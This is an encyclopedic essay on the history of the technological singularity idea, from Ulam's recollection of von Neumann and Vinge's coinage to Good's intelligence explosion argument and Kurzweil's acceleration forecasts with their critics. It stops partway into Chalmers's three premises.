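# The Technological Singularity: Accelerating Progress, Self-Improving Machines and the Future of Human Affairs

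## What the technological singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs as we know them could not continue. In most current versions, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, and machines then set the pace of progress. Writers disagree about what defines the singularity and whether it will happen, and some doubt that it would be a single event rather than a long period of history.

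The phrase about human affairs comes from a memorial to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and the early electronic computer. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in February 1957. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, Ulam adds, "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

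This is Ulam's report of a conversation, with no date and no quotation marks, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own statement. Ulam does use quotation marks in the sentence just before it, where von Neumann worries that humanity may one day lose its curiosity about science. Ulam also does not make clear which of the two men came up with the word "singularity". EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity* adds to the confusion by dating von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, a year after his death.

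Ulam writes only that progress appears to be approaching a singularity. He gives no date and does not say what would follow. He does not mention thinking machines either, although von Neumann spent his last working years on the theory of automata and Ulam describes that work a few pages later. The remark is famous, but it is a secondhand report of an impression, and Ulam gives some evidence of how reliable von Neumann's forecasts were. He says von Neumann was mostly right about the events leading to the Second World War but wrong after the war in his conviction that another calamity was imminent. Ulam suspects that von Neumann took too purely rational a view of history.

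### What "singularity" means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Ulam's phrase, "essential singularity", is a technical term in the theory of complex functions for a different kind of irregularity. In any neighbourhood of such a point, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so it neither settles towards one value nor climbs steadily to infinity.

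Both men would have known this. If Ulam meant the term technically, he was describing a point where a pattern stops holding rather than a curve shooting upwards. A page later he says that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where its values are known. That procedure breaks down at a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, and he may simply have used a familiar word.

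Physicists use "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite density and infinitely curved space-time. Most take this as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon is a surface around the centre. No light or other signal can escape from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. People who discuss the technological singularity tend to borrow both the breakdown at the centre and the horizon that nobody outside can see past, without distinguishing them.

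Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who gave the word "singularity" its technological sense, started with the analogy of a black hole and later used a mathematical one as well. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), a set of lecture notes, explains that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Vinge takes from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to predict. Readers of the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil usually explain the term with a curve instead. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the name from a function that shoots off towards infinity, and identifies that function with the rate of progress.

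Whether a curve of progress contains a mathematical singularity depends on how it grows, and the differences are easiest to see in doubling times.

- **Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time. A quantity that doubles every ten years is about a thousand times larger after a century and about a million times larger after two. It is never infinite at any date.
- **Super-exponential growth** eventually outpaces every exponential. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, the third three and a third, the fourth two and a half, and so on, each time ten years divided by the number of the doubling. The doublings come ever faster, but the years they take still add up without limit, so the quantity stays finite at every date.
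- **Hyperbolic growth** is the super-exponential case in which doubling times shrink so fast that the curve does reach infinity. If the doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, each half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into twenty years.

Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil's best-known claims are about exponentials, which have no singularity however steep they look, so he uses the word as a metaphor, although the popular explanation of the name may suggest otherwise.

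*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term in use. One is the literal meaning, infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few, if any, people find plausible. He also complains that the word leads people to assume a technological singularity must be a mathematical one, and then to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That dismissal is hasty, because a model that goes to infinity in some year is certainly wrong about that year but may describe the growth beforehand quite well. Sandberg, following work by Johansen and Sornette on population and economic data, treats the infinity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, something like a phase transition.

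### How the word spread

The idea that machines might bring about the change is older than the name "singularity". In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued, without using the word, that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity, would design still better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge applied the term "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, first on a scientific panel in 1982 and then in print. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, under *Singularity*, gives his piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine as its earliest citation. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the same piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would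 then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his concern was professional, because he thought science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. To set a story more than a century ahead, he thought, they needed a nuclear war along the way to hold progress back.

Ten years later he presented a fuller essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped sponsor. It quotes both Ulam and Good, and later readers met the two together largely through it. Vinge himself distinguished their ideas. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In a 2001 interview, which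 the *Historical Dictionary* also cites, he allowed that von Neumann too had imagined progress becoming unknowable. But he repeated that the idea was not quite the same, because what mattered was that technology would create something smarter than humans.

The distinction did not last. By 1989, a character in a story by Marc Stiegler was explaining Vinge's Singularity as a time when technology changes so quickly that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This definition is based on the speed of change and doesn't involve a superhuman mind.

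Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much larger public. It argues at length that technological progress drives its own acceleration. In 2011 a *New Yorker* writer credited the term to Kurzweil but explained it as the moment when artificial intelligence matches or exceeds human intelligence, which was still closer to Vinge's meaning.

### Transhumanists and Extropians

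In the years between Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's book, much of the debate took place among transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their present limits of body, mind and lifespan. The biologist Julian Huxley gave the view its name. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) dates his use of the word to a 1951 lecture, correcting the date of 1927 given in many histories. In a 1957 essay, which *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* reproduces in part, Huxley hoped that humanity would reach "the threshold of a new kind of existence". He expected the change to be as great as the one that separates modern people from Peking man.

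The modern transhumanist movement took shape around the magazine *Extropy*. According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The title is a coined word for the opposite of entropy. The magazine's readers came to call themselves Extropians, and they were optimistic about technology and mostly libertarian. Bostrom judges that their email list mattered more than their conferences. He says the quality of its discussions varied widely, but at its best the list explored the consequences of future technologies in more depth than the books and journals of the day. In 1998 Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the movement a more academic footing.

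The singularity naturally appealed to such people, who already wanted longer lives and greater minds. They hoped to get them through future technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing or uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer that runs it. A superhuman intelligence might deliver all of these within a short time. Vinge wrote in his essay that in the best case humans would become their own successors and could live about as long as the universe allowed, but he also thought that physical extinction was possible.

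But transhumanists never had to believe in the singularity. Bostrom reports that some think it likely, while others expect that progress in artificial intelligence will never bring very sudden change. He adds that transhumanism does not depend on such radical technologies, since drugs, prosthetics and genetic engineering could transform human life without them.

The Extropians used the word "singularity" differently from Vinge. In an entry from about 1998 in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey describe the Singularity as the time when technological progress is fastest. They reason that a new technology such as agriculture lets the population grow, and that more people means more brains at work, so the next technology arrives sooner. Eventually physical limits such as the speed of light slow progress down, so there must be a single moment when it is fastest,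 after which it decelerates. They interpret Vinge's singularity as a horizon, the date beyond which people can say nothing useful about the future, and they expect that horizon to recede as time passes.

### Separating the claims

By the late 1990s some of the participants had noticed that they were talking past one another. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's version of the idea. Hanson (1998) recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the argument moved to the Extropians' list for two weeks in September.

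Bostrom's comment contained the division that later writers have kept. He found at least three separate claims under the one name:

- *Verticality*: technological change becomes extremely fast.
- *Superintelligence*: someone creates an intellect that greatly exceeds humans.
- *Unpredictability*: there is a date beyond which present people cannot usefully foresee events.

Any of these could be true without the others. A civilisation might change very fast without superhuman minds, and superhuman minds might arrive and still behave in ways that people could partly foresee. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which were part of the definition. If superintelligence came and change was very fast, but the future stayed partly predictable, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether Vinge had been wrong about what one was like. Bostrom called this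 a purely verbal question, though one worth settling.

Vinge's replies partly settle what he meant by "singularity". In one that Hanson quotes, Vinge describes verticality as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. In another, preserved in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he reduces his view to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continuing technical progress, and once it exists, progress will take forms that are "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This definition leaves out speed and treats unpredictability as a matter of degree. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that he left undefended his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, which were not part of the concept. The complaint is partly fair, since such a modest claim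 is hard to refute and most of the excitement about the singularity came from its timing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the same list who later founded an AI safety research institute, took the sorting further. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes three schools of thought and gives each a fairly cautious core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
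| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can date future technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before | Only a mind at least as smart could know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
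| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so smarter minds could make still smarter minds, in a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and the loop runs away to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky says the core claims support one another. He does not explain how, but the links are easy to infer. If technology builds on itself, it should eventually produce tools that improve on human intelligence. If intelligence produces technology, better minds should speed up technological change. And a world in which minds keep improving is likely to differ from ours in more than its technology. A person can accept all three claims without contradiction, and many people do.

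The strong versions of these claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will do in 2099. If nobody can foresee what such minds will do, the forecast is worthless. If those minds set off an intelligence explosion, the forecast is far too slow, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors would work much faster than the human researchers who set the earlier pace. Yudkowsky stops there, but the two strong claims that defeat the forecast are also in tension with each other. The claim that self-improvement will continue all the way to superintelligence before it meets physical limits is itself a prediction about what happens after minds surpass ours.

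But the schools disagree only about the time after machines overtake people. Smooth curves might be an excellent guide until then and useless afterward, so someone who used them only to estimate the date would contradict neither of the other schools. Vinge also doesn't fit the absolute version of his school very neatly. According to a biographical page from Elon University, he says that things are "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, but in 1998 he persuaded Hanson that he did not mean this literally.

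Yudkowsky criticizes the Extropian definition of the singularity as the moment of fastest progress, saying that a school of thought needs an argument and not just a definition. That is a little unfair, since the FAQ entry does argue that such a moment must come. But Yudkowsky is right that the entry doesn't explain why the moment would matter.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, and also described the change as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. These statements contradict each other if "singularity" has its mathematical meaning, but they are compatible if it means very fast change. If it refers to superintelligence, the first statement would need separate evidence.

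This history has produced four positions. Kurzweil and his followers hold that technological progress itself accelerates to a singularity, as part of a pattern much older than computers. Good and Yudkowsky emphasize machines that design better machines, regardless of the long-term historical trend. Vinge holds that greater-than-human intelligence marks a limit to what people can foresee. Critics expect no singularity, some because they think growth always meets limits, others because they doubt the argument's assumptions about how intelligence works.

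People disagree about whether the long record of population and output shows runaway growth or a series of spurts that each levelled off. They also disagree about whether a self-improving machine's gains in ability would be enough to overcome the growing difficulty of each further gain. AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, but people dispute whether the resulting speed-up is large enough to sustain itself. Ulam's phrase also raises the question of whether human affairs could continue through an explosion, and in what form, which would remain open even if everyone agreed that one was coming.

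## The view that technological progress itself accelerates to a singularity

Long before Kurzweil, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in history. He derived it in 1904 from the rate at which coal production was doubling, and later extended it to thought itself. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil has far more data, and his curve stays finite, but he argues in much the same way. He measures how fast particular technologies improve and concludes that a general law drives progress as a whole.

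### How better tools lead to better tools

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, so each improvement speeds up later ones. Engineers with computer-aided design, for example, can produce the next generation of computers sooner. He thinks every evolutionary process, including biological evolution, works this way. DNA gave living things a way to record what had worked, which made later changes faster. Then a species with a capable brain and a thumb began to make tools, and technology soon changed much faster than genes could. In his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and by the year 1000 a major change in technology took only a century or two.

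Ray Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to get this figure by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end; continuous compounding gives about 15,000 years. The difference hardly matters, because overall progress, unlike computer speed, has no agreed unit of measurement.

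Kurzweil accepts that no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Under his law, researchers then look harder for a replacement, and the new technology continues the growth. Over a long enough period, the successive S-curves look like one smooth exponential. By his count this has happened four times in computing, which moved from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

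Critics point out that exponential growth can end when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they exhaust their food. Kurzweil answers that technological progress relies on the tools from the last round of invention and the new options that a changing environment keeps providing, and that neither runs out. He concedes that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he doesn't expect that limit to constrain progress this century.

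### Why he expects doubly exponential growth

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that the growth was speeding up. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

He explains this with a simple model. Suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to what people know about building computers, and that they gain this knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially. More money buys more computing, so knowledge accumulates faster and the doubling time shrinks. The result is doubly exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. (The general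 formula he writes down contains a slip and simplifies to something slower, but solving his equations correctly does give a double exponential.)

Such a curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, as Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the formula Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines, the doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2000 to about eight months in 2045. Growth is very fast by then, but the curve has no special point in 2045 or any other year.

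Kurzweil agrees. He describes the singularity as a nearly vertical phase of growth that looks like a break only to people with present-day minds, and says that mathematically "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) adds that the word "singularity" should suggest the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity.

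Kurzweil discussed the mathematics with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in the 2003 *Singularity Math Trialogue*. He doubted that any real quantity becomes infinite, but Moravec's equations do reach infinity. Ord notes that they let the labour of AI systems speed up Moore's law.

Whether computing power becomes infinite in Kurzweil's model depends on how knowledge improves computers. He assumes that each new piece of knowledge adds a fixed amount of computing power, in which case the feedback loop alone gives exponential growth. If each piece multiplied computing power instead, the same loop would reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's assumption keeps his model finite, but he calls it conservative and thinks that innovations generally multiply one another's effects. The better reason for ruling out infinity is the limit, which he concedes elsewhere, on how much computation matter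 and energy can support.

### Human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can do, and that the singularity will come in 2045. His 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates, and in 2025 *Machines of Loving Grace* still gives them as his forecasts.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that every connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 20 million billion calculations a second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023, though elsewhere in the same essay he gave the date as 2020. He projected such fast growth in computing power per dollar that a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only three or four years. For the software, he expected researchers to scan the brain in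 detail and copy its methods. He thought that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells could do the scanning from inside the brain's capillaries.

Kurzweil expects a machine that reaches human level to go well beyond it, because computers are faster, remember perfectly and can pass a skill to other machines in seconds. He expects people to keep up by merging with the machines, and says this will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045.

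The billion also comes from the hardware trend. According to the newsletter *Halfway to the Singularity*, if the trend continues, the world will be producing 10<sup>35</sup> operations per second of new computing capacity each year by the mid-2040s. That is roughly a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains together. So 2045 is a threshold he picked on a smooth curve. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) even calls the singularity a "future period" during which "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered".

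His record as a forecaster is hard to judge. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports how he graded 108 predictions from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009, 13 essentially correct, three partially correct, two off by ten years and one wrong. These favorable ratings are less convincing because they are his own, and the magazine calls the scoring "difficult and contentious".

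Some forecasts are specific enough to check. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina for full-immersion virtual reality. This did not happen. His 2001 prediction that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s was closer, since large language models could do that reasonably well by the early 2020s.

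His hardware curve has done worse. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that in 2023, on Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought about a hundred times less computing than the curve required. A newsletter is a weak source for this, but if the figure is right, computing kept getting cheaper exponentially without the extra acceleration that doubly exponential growth requires. Starting from the curve's value for 2000, computing per dollar would have doubled about every eighteen months on average, whereas the formula has the doubling time falling from fourteen months to eleven.

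### Modis on milestones and S-curves

*The Singularity Is Near* also draws on evidence from outside computing. A central chart near the beginning shows major events since the Big Bang getting closer together towards the present. The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, who thinks they don't support the book's conclusion.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he made the dataset by collecting 302 milestones from about a dozen independent lists and grouping them into 28 clusters, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. To turn dates into amounts of change, he assumed that all 28 were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone introduced multiplied by the time until the next one, so a short gap counts as a large change by definition.

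He acknowledges the weaknesses of these lists. One had no dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most contributors covered only their own discipline's part of history, so the coverage was uneven.

Modis then fitted two curves to the amount of change at each milestone. In the first, change grows exponentially from one milestone to the next. In the second, it rises, peaks and falls, as the speed of growth does along an S-curve. Both fit the past well, the second slightly better, but they give very different dates for future milestones.

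| Milestone | Date on the S-curve | Date on the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential version, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking, and change becomes infinite by about 2023. This is hyperbolic growth in calendar time, so the milestone chart has a mathematical singularity, which Kurzweil's computing curve lacks. Kurzweil rejected extending the chart in this way when the writer Kevin Kelly criticised it.

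One version of the exponential trend predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, observes that none of this size appeared. His own S-curve also did poorly. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years before the S-curve predicted one. He has since refitted the curve to 14 milestones beginning with the domestication of fire, and now expects the next in 2050–2052. The new data include 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. With so few points, and so much freedom in choosing them, the method can't show whether change is about to slow down or accelerate to a singularity.

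Modis himself raises the most damaging doubt, which applies to both curves. People remember fewer distant events than recent ones, and this alone could make the milestones crowd together towards the present. He recalls someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. If this bias explains all of the crowding, there may be no large-scale acceleration for either curve to describe.

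He also argues more generally that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential early on. By the time an S-curve differs from an exponential by 15 percent, it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling and can grow only about sevenfold more. From this and a few examples, he concludes that the trends Kurzweil thinks are about to explode will grow by a factor of fourteen at most.

That conclusion follows only if growth has already begun to slow from its exponential pace. While the data still fit an exponential, they don't show whether the ceiling is ten times higher or ten million times higher. To estimate the ceiling, Modis treats Kurzweil's "knee", the point at which exponential growth supposedly takes off, as a position on an S-curve, although he also points out that exponentials have no knees.

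Later events also contradicted two of his examples. He cited US oil production, but within a few years fracking raised it to record levels, which fits Kurzweil's claim that new methods extend growth when old ones reach their limits. He also thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but it now exceeds 90 percent.

Modis replies that a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve that also levels off, as happened with the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four bursts over three centuries. Kurzweil agrees that computing must level off eventually, but they disagree about how high the limit is, and past S-curves in other fields are little help in estimating it.

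### Allen and Greaves on the complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a different objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because running existing software faster does not make it intelligent. To write intelligent software, researchers would first need a scientific understanding of human cognition, and researchers were "just scraping the surface" of it. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, quotes their article and Kurzweil's reply at length.

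Allen and Greaves did not expect that understanding to accelerate. They argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the complexity brake. The extracts in *Existential risk from AI* add that progress in neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research is irregular, with unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work. Scanning the brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats Allen and Greaves's comparison with a bird, whose anatomy alone does not explain how it flies.

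Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. Allen and Greaves had written that laws like his "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that this confuses a single method with the overall trend, since computing went on improving after vacuum tubes stopped shrinking. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which the behaviour of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule.

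The comparison of technology to a gas is weak. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules whose random motions average out. Technology has far fewer projects, and they depend on one another, so a single physical limit or a shortage of money can slow many of them at once.

Kurzweil replied that the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Its structure must therefore be highly repetitive, which leaves researchers much less to understand than the finished organ suggests. Experience adds more information, but AI systems can learn too. This argument shows that the brain's initial design is compact, but not that it is easy to work out, since a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to explain.

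AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument step by step and identifies three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that they gave too little support for this claim, and that judging it would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

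Allen and Greaves were most clearly mistaken about building intelligent machines from scratch. Researchers have since trained neural networks that converse, write programs and help with AI research, without any deep scientific theory of human cognition. The complexity brake may still slow the science of the mind, but building capable machines has depended on that science much less than Allen and Greaves thought. It has also depended on brain scanning much less than Kurzweil thought, though his reply acknowledged that much of AI had advanced without insight into the brain.

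### Why a computing trend does not date machine intelligence

Allen and Greaves were right that a trend in hardware does not establish a trend in intelligence, because calculations per second measure only a machine's computing power. Kurzweil accepts this and calls hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

The same smooth chart of computer prices is consistent with several patterns of growth in machine ability. Suppose computing power doubles every year. If each doubling adds the same amount of ability, ability grows linearly. If an ability depends on an algorithm that nobody has found, it may be missing for decades and then appear suddenly. If machines begin to improve the algorithms themselves, ability may grow faster than computing power.

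Recent experience shows that the connection is loose. Computing per dollar seems to have fallen well behind Kurzweil's curve, but machines learned to read only a few years after he said they would. AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending far more on computing, and researchers found better ways to train neural networks. Kurzweil's model includes rising spending only as something that makes computers improve faster, and it has no term for better AI software. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have been right about the date, but that alone will not confirm the law he derived it from.

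## The view that machines improving machines would cause an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil bases his forecast on a trend in computing that began long before anyone tried to build an intelligent machine. The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that trend. It concerns what would happen after one machine became better than people at designing machines, whenever that might be.

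### Good's argument and the gap in it

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in three sentences that most later writers quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasons that an ultraintelligent machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argues, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

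As Gizmodo points out, writers on the singularity nearly always leave out that last condition. The condition applies only to the claim about the last invention. A machine that did not cooperate could still set off an explosion, but people might then need further inventions to protect themselves. Good expected the machine to supply the method of control, so people would have to trust the advice of the machine they were trying to control.

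Set out as steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Each of those machines could design a better one in turn.
5. So machine intelligence would grow explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

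Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 doesn't follow from anything above it, and step 5 doesn't follow even from step 4. A machine might design better than people do and still be unable to improve on itself. And if every machine could design a better one, the gains might shrink. In an example that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives in *The Singularity*, one generation improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. The improvements never stop, but they never add up to more than about 21 percent. Each improvement might also take longer than the last, because a slightly better machine may face a much harder problem. (Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec later put the timing into equations.)

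Good addressed the gap, though not in the famous passage. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already made a similar guess. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, but one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only a few percent more than one equivalent to an ordinary baby.

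Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". Past that point, he expected excellent machines to become plentiful after "only a very short transition period". He therefore argued that researchers should work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

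These guesses concern the cost of going from an ordinary machine to a superhuman one. They are no reason to think that its successors would keep improving. In 1962 Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, he hoped for an explosion through specially bred men and women instead.

Von Neumann had also written of a "critical size" in work on self-reproducing machines that he began in the late 1940s. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) quote the passage in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Machines below the critical size can build only simpler machines, but above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. This is much closer to Good's idea than the conversation Ulam reported, but von Neumann claims only that such growth is possible "if properly arranged".

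Zhang and his co-authors also use a distinction, which they credit to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that helps locate the gap in Good's argument. In weak self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed design, so it eventually runs into diminishing returns. In strong self-improvement, which Good's conclusion requires, the system gets better at improving itself.

### Survival, forecasts and the theory of meaning

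Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He hardly defends this claim, and comes closest when he estimates what such a machine would be worth. He cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and suggests valuing the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he says the sign of this figure is uncertain, because the human race might become redundant. In 1959 he had been more even-handed, writing that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

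His dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he more cautiously called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. These errors don't affect the argument, which would apply equally to a machine built in 2100.

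Most of the 1965 paper presents a theory of how the brain stores meaning, which Good thought would help people design the machine. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that each element of conscious thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that fire together for up to half a second and keep the rest of the cortex fairly quiet. Good added subassemblies, which are smaller and more tightly connected groups that stay active after the assembly breaks up, typically for about ten seconds. In Good's theory, one idea calls another to mind largely because the two share subassemblies, and the meaning of a sentence is the set of subassemblies it leaves active. Two sentences mean nearly the same thing if they leave nearly the same set active.

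Good argued that brains store meanings because it saves space. Suppose there are a hundred ways to express each idea. A brain that linked sentences would need 10,000 links for every pair of related ideas, whereas a brain that linked meanings would need only one. He thought a machine would have to save space in the same way.

So he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a vast artificial neural network with millions of parts working at once, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. It would learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does, and nobody would have to solve the problems of semantics beforehand because the network would learn meanings for itself. Good predicted the machine's design much more accurately than its date. Engineers never built the radio-linked neurons, and today's language models don't have subassemblies, but they are very large neural networks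 that learned to handle meaning without anyone programming it in.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers wanted to restate Good's argument so clearly that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises.

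1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

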